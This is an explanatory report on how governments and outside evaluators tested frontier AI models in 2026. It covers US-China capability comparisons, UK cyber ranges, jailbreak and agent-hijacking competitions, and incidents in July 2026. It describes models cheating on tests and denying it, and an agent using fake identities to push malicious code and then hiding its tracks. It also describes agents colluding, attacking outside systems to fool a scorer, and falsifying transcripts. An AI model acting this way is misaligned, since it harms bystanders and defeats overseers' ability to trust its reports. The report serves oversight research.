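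The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is longer than the four-month lag on UK AISI's short tasks, but Epoch combines results in its own index, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

All these estimates can hide the size of the remaining gap. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as DeepSeek V4, scored 460 points higher, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

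### Safeguards and political content

CAISI also tests how easily people can misuse a model. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to take control of the agent. In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on American frontier models. GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on it ever worked, but attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically for each model succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models.

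The results on refusals were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused to build an exploit in ExploitBench, where the instructions don't mention any criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so this result doesn't show how useful they would be.

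Refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Even without retraining, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

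The political tests measure how often a model's answers agree with talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the agreement. The tests cover only one government's narratives, so they can't show whether American models have a political slant. CAISI included no political tests in its assessments of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

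### Can CAISI judge its own country's rivals?

One objection to these assessments is that CAISI has a reason to make the gap between American and Chinese models look large. Its parent, the Commerce Department, has the job of promoting American companies, and the AI Action Plan also has CAISI assess the state of international competition. When CAISI released the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI could make the gap look larger without falsifying a score, through its choice of benchmarks, budgets and wording in the summary. Its description of Kimi K2's progress as modest is a small example of such wording.

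Outsiders also can't check the private tests. Two of these, PortBench and a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, are part of the basis for the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4, and they were among the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst. The hijacking and refusal tests are private too. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but the July report describes it in only a few lines.

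CAISI has a fairly good reply. It says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It publishes its settings and its formula, and has reported results unfavorable to American companies, such as DeepSeek V4's lower costs. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

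The models are open-weight, so other people can run them. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 in October, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. The model first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below its predecessor. Staff read the logs and found that it had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and its average rose to 8.34.

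That is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai reported. CAISI's figure was higher, about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese institute made only one. For GLM-5.2, the Japanese institute's corrected score was 21.0%, almost the same as CAISI's 21.4%.

The Japanese test also shows how badly an honest evaluator can underestimate an unfamiliar model. CAISI's check against Z.ai's published scores might not have caught this fault, because GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions and the fault arose over many steps of tool use. But CAISI followed Z.ai's advice on preserving the model's reasoning between steps, which probably kept it from making the same mistake.

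Other evaluators broadly agree on how the models rank. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model it had tested, though still behind the leading models. UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 are also consistent with this ranking, but UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so its results are not a fully independent check.

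However, nearly all of this agreement concerns cyber, and much of it comes from one public benchmark. Even in cyber, scores differ between reports. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint report on Kimi K3 gave it 24% six days later without explaining the change. So there is good reason to trust CAISI's cyber ranking, but less reason to trust its precise scores or its estimate of the overall gap. CAISI could strengthen that estimate by letting a team from another country run PortBench on both American and Chinese models, and by publishing old tasks whenever it replaces them.

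## The United Kingdom's cyber tests and the incident of 2026

UK AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI since 2023, and its cyber tests supported much of the comparison between Chinese and American models. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. By 2026 they were finishing the institute's hardest ones, and in July of that year some of them took action against real people during a test.

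### Three measures of cyber ability

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag challenges of the kind the institutes used in 2024. UK AISI now grades them at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates the expert level with ten or more years of experience. Each challenge tests a single skill, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does from its compiled code.

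A real attack chains many such steps together, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The range called The Last Ones imitates a company network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, meaning the computers that run industrial equipment. Evaluators record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, so they can see progress even when every attempt fails.

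The third measure is the length of task that a model can finish alone. UK AISI assigns each of its short tasks the time an expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to estimate its time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes when the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

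Time horizons make it possible to express progress as a doubling time. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time, D, at 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

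### Results in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI tested one version before results were announced that spring and a newer version afterwards, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Token limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | Expert challenges | 5 per challenge | 50 million | 73% solved |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million | Finished 3 times |
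| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million | Finished 6 times |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 100 million | Finished 3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million | Finished 3 times |

No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By July 2026, even an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had completed a simulated attack on a company network.

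Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar success rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten attempts and 31% to 83% for six, so the newer Mythos Preview may be no better at The Last Ones than the first version. Still, the results show that a model can finish both attacks unaided, which may matter more to a government than the exact success rate.

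The ranges are easier than most real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. UK AISI therefore limited its claim to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. It also concluded little about the model's skill with industrial equipment from the first version's failure on Cooling Tower, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

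The time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was no longer a useful measure for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Estimating it requires some tasks on which the model succeeds less often than that. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well after UK AISI removed the token limit. UK AISI could tell that both models had beaten the earlier trend, but not by how much, or whether a faster trend had begun.

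### How much computing to allow

An agent can keep trying until the evaluator stops it, so every score depends partly on when that happens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. UK AISI then tried different budgets on seven benchmarks for *More compute, more capability*. The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* that success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing power, with notable gains in cyber and software tasks. Tasks that take people longer also took the models more tokens, and newer models gained the most from a larger budget.

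This last finding makes comparisons over time difficult. Suppose an old model solves 40% of a set of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 44% with 50 million, while a new model solves 60% and 85%. The new model leads by 20 points on the small budget and 41 on the large one. An evaluator who has only the old model's score on the small budget and compares it with the new model's score on the large one will see a lead of 45 points, 4 of which appear only because the old model had the smaller budget.

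UK AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit when it measures time horizons so that it can compare models from different years. It accepts that this understates what they can do. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit. The low limit probably also understates the pace of progress, because it holds back the newest models most. The results with large token budgets are therefore a better guide to what a well-funded criminal could do.

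The institute publishes the whole curve of results against tokens for The Last Ones, so it does not have to choose one token budget. But long runs are expensive, so there are fewer of them to support the results at higher token counts. Three of the older models each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million.

### Cheating, and how transcripts correct a score

A score can also be too high because the model found a way around the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, by a shortcut the task was not supposed to allow. The definition has to refer to scope because the model is supposed to break into the target in a hacking test. Attacking the computer that runs the test is cheating, and so is searching the internet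 for the solution. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anybody.

UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Even if the runs were independent, the margin of error on the GPT-5.4 figure is about 3 points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and the institute suspects that training details matter more.

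These rates came from a language model that read each transcript and labelled both single actions and whole runs. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found. It can still miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

Easier methods of detecting the cheating did badly. When evaluators asked the models about their own behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works, often didn't mention the cheating. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating itself. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

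Evaluators can use transcripts to see which successes to doubt, but they still have to decide how to score them. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on ten of those, counting the ten as failures gives a score of 50%. That may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of them properly without the shortcut. Dropping the ten tasks gives a score of 50 out of 90, or 56%, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the dropped ones. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the tasks again, if the evaluator still has access to the model.

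Reading transcripts can also raise a score. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty use of tools. A failure caused by broken tools does not show that the model lacks the ability. CAISI has done similar work with its own system for reading transcripts in Inspect, and UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it.

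UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. This is reassuring only about cheating that reviewers can recognise. The review also takes time and doesn't always make a result usable. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which UK AISI cites as a warning.

The July post also described a test that was impossible to solve because UK AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. UK AISI strengthened its systems in response, but the agents in its cyber tests could still reach the rest of the internet. Four days after the post appeared, some of them began to act against people online.

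### The incident of July 2026

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. UK AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 of the runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in the public versions of the models.

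Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow.

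One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on the work of others, so this share is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way by itself.

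UK AISI found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. People prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm.

It discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The response was quick, but the agents had been acting out of scope for up to three days, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

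The agents used internet access that UK AISI had given them, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems. The institute had given them no instruction to avoid real people, because it did not think one was necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within its scope. Impossible tasks may make a model more likely to break rules, but this can't fully explain what happened, since agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

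### What caused it

One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. If the model attacked because it had misjudged the situation, better information should have stopped it.

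When the record of a long-running agent's work gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated the internet's replies so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

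The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in three of 25 samples. The summary was an unusual place for this instruction, since instructions about scope normally come from the user or the system's operator, but the instruction was clear.

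Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also keep. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", by which they mean reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's chosen approach is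 acceptable.

They did not find out why training had produced this. They raise the possibility that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Testing this would require detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests that a partner had wrongly connected to the internet. It said the models had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had relied on what the models said about their own beliefs. It concluded that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as not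 real. This is a serious weakness in any safeguard that depends on reading what a model writes.

UK AISI and Anthropic shared findings during the October inquiry. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two sides agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

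### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, complicates these results in two opposite ways. A model may behave well because it suspects its alignment is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Opus 5.5 in their reconstruction of the incident, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and this awareness generally led models not to attack. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may instead behave badly because it treats the victims as fictional. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

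Suppose a model considers, in 960 of 1,000 tests, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It may not be sure, but evaluators have only 40 tests that show how it acts without that suspicion. Even if it behaved well in all 40, the true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. The 40 might also be unusual in some other way, such as being the easiest tasks.

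Good behaviour from a model that often suspects a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in real use. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, even when the model has written that everything is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking it seriously because some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are in real use, and in July Mythos 5 wrote that real people were simulated. But a model that correctly believes nobody can get hurt has a decent reason to attack in an exercise, so a high rate of attacks in simulations may overstate the danger. This makes the rate hard to interpret. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it recreated its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, but the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

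More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment), had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

### Rebuilding the test environment

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out three changes, which the institute made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

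The first change was tighter control of internet access. Open access is no longer standard in cyber tests, and staff must now justify granting any. The second was live monitoring of tests, which can flag or block out-of-scope actions. The third was a review of the institute's test design, including checks that the intended solution works. These checks also make scores more valid, because failing an impossible task does not measure a model's ability.

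Under these controls, a model may look less capable than it would be in the hands of a criminal, who can use the whole internet. UK AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic enough by controlling access in detail instead of removing it. It should report each model's internet access alongside its token budget, since scores from before and after July 2026 may not be comparable.

### Ten American practices for such incidents

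UK AISI's incident was one of several that summer in which agents went beyond their tasks. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It has ten practices in five stages, and the British incident illustrates most of them.

| Stage | Practice | UK AISI in 2026 |
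|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Gave agents open internet access and no explicit limits on using it |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Began its review within minutes of the alert |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Relied on general security monitoring |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Had no monitor built for the test, and added one later |
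| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Reviewed all 122 runs with software and experts |
| Respond | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Ended all runs within an hour |
| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before resuming | Paused its riskiest tests for about two months |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, and others |
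| Report | 9. Notifying government | Is part of the government |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Published its first account on 4 August |

Practice 1 would have made the most difference in July. It advises giving agents only the access they need, preferably to a list of approved addresses through a monitored gateway. It also recommends single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents, which are meant to prevent the kind of cooperation UK AISI saw. Operators should tell agents what is in scope, but also expect them to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The inquiry's results support doing both, since Mythos 5 usually, but not always, obeyed an explicit instruction not to attack.

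Under practice 2, organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity, rehearse their response, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel could have helped in July, when people outside the institute were looking at the malicious code.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. An event can count even if nobody outside is harmed, and events that nearly became incidents count as near-misses. This broad definition is sensible because an evaluator who waits for harm will learn of the problem too late.

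But the definition depends heavily on the word "significant". UK AISI's monitor detected attempted cheating in roughly one run in ten, and an evaluator can't treat every online search for an answer as an emergency. The agencies leave severity scores to future work. The definition also excludes actions that an adversary instructed, for example through text planted for the agent to read. It's unclear how the definition would apply to the agents that followed another agent's messages in July, since nobody had told the first agent to leave those messages.

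Practice 2 also covers partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. UK AISI turned to METR only after the incident, and was still settling the scope of METR's review when it published its first account. By late October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts. METR also investigated OpenAI's July incident.

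## Outside researchers as contractors, contestants and reviewers

Government institutes don't have enough staff to write every test, attack every model and investigate every accident, so much of this work goes to people outside both government and the AI developers. Their access varies widely. A contestant in a red-teaming competition may not know which model is under attack, while a few METR staff now have desks at Anthropic.

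### Building tests for the institutes

UK AISI and Irregular, the security firm that later tested GLM-5.3, wrote a study together on token budgets in cyber tests. Joint research gives a government team access to specialists it might struggle to hire. It also makes Irregular's results a slightly weaker check on the institute's own, because the two have worked on methods together.

METR does some paid work for governments. It says it has a contract with the EU AI Office to advise on measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

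In November 2024, UK AISI also offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities and for agent scaffolds. A bounty can reach people who wouldn't bid for a government contract, such as a doctoral student with one good idea. But the institute has to check each task carefully, including whether anyone can solve it.

### Sharing the software but not the secrets

An evaluation written in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework, has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks and any answers. The solver controls how the model works on a task, including the prompt, the tools and the number of steps. The scorer marks the result by matching text, running code or using another model. A team can change one part without changing the others. Inspect saves a log of the settings, the transcripts and the score on each task.

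Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests in this format, including GPQA-Diamond and Cybench. A university that doubts a published Cybench score can download the test and run it on the model instead of rebuilding the test from a description. The scores might still differ if the original evaluator used a private scaffold or the developer has since changed the model.

An institute can use the same software for tests it never publishes, keeping its private tasks, jailbreaks and transcripts of unreleased models on its own computers. If two governments use Inspect, one can also give the other a secret test as working code, so the other can repeat it exactly.

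### Prizes for breaking models

Red-teaming competitions bring in far more people than any institute could employ. The security company Gray Swan ran one with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants tried to make AI agents carry out 44 harmful behaviours, which the organisers released in four waves. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, and Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). Four days before the competition ended, Gray Swan (2025) announced that US AISI had joined UK AISI as a judge.

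About 3.4% of the attempts worked. Contestants learn from their failures and have a reason to repeat whatever wins money, so this figure isn't the chance that a typical attack will succeed. Gray Swan hid the models' names while the contest ran so that contestants couldn't single out a company they disliked or assume that a famous model would be hard to break.

CAISI later helped analyse another Gray Swan competition, on agent hijacking. NIST reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models while the models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that "no model came out clean" and puts the totals at 464 people and over 272,000 attacks.

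That result is less useful for comparing the models. If contestants had spread their attacks evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000. A model hijacked by one attack in 1,000 would have failed about 21 times, and one hijacked by one in 20 would have failed about 1,050 times. Both would be recorded as hijacked, although the second is 50 times as easy to hijack. Like other red-teaming, a competition mainly shows that an attack exists. To rank models, evaluators need the success rates, preferably from the same attacks on every model.

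Organisers can safely publish totals like these, but publishing a successful attack is riskier because it may also work on agents that companies already sell. CAISI analysed the data with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers, so some of the companies that had to fix the weaknesses took part. The drawback is that these companies also helped interpret attacks on their own products.

### Six days at OpenAI

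In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a known flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, works for the research group Redwood Research.

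The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to the investigators, OpenAI hadn't switched on the check for how answers were obtained.

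The agents had also falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators saw were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, this is a bad sign for evaluators who treat transcripts as reliable records.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the message board. To check how complete the set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other outside reviewers should copy this check, because it needs little from the company beyond two sets of records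 that can be compared.

They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't run the internal model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. That ruled out experiments on whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances.

The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. The model wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes the investigators on an agent that submitted malicious code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

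OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. The company also removed some figures. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

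### Two reviews of Anthropic

An outsider's access can change a lot in a few weeks, as METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

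In its review, published on 20 October, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

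By then Anthropic had started giving METR much deeper access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up research enough to be dangerous. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

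According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

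| METR's work in 2026 | What it saw | What the company could do | What the company cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Redact non-public information | Some figures and most direct quotations |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

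The reviewers with the most access to Anthropic had to leave out most of their best evidence, while those with the least could publish everything they wrote. This is partly because they reviewed different subjects, and research methods are more valuable to a competitor than an argument about misalignment. But deep access also tends to limit what outsiders can publish, because they see more of a company's secrets.

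An evaluator also has to protect what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use code names. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR explains in its *Updates* that it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

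### Conditions for independence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it looks for evaluators with expertise and independence. Independent evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially.

METR meets the financial condition fairly well. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which was worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI inquiry. Thousands of confidential transcripts would be hard to analyse any other way, but an evaluator should disclose the amount, as METR did.

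Few other evaluators can raise that much from donors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. An evaluator would then have less reason to please the company it was testing. It would still depend on the industry for money, so someone other than the companies should decide who gets it.

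Personal ties are harder to deal with. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from this work if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Conflicts of interest can also arise with governments. METR's review of UK AISI's July incident examines one of METR's funders.

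Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors. Companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026, but that promise is also voluntary.

### Do evaluators soften their findings?

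An evaluator that needs a company's permission to come back has a reason to soften its criticism. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong praised their work but argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had control over the text and over future access.

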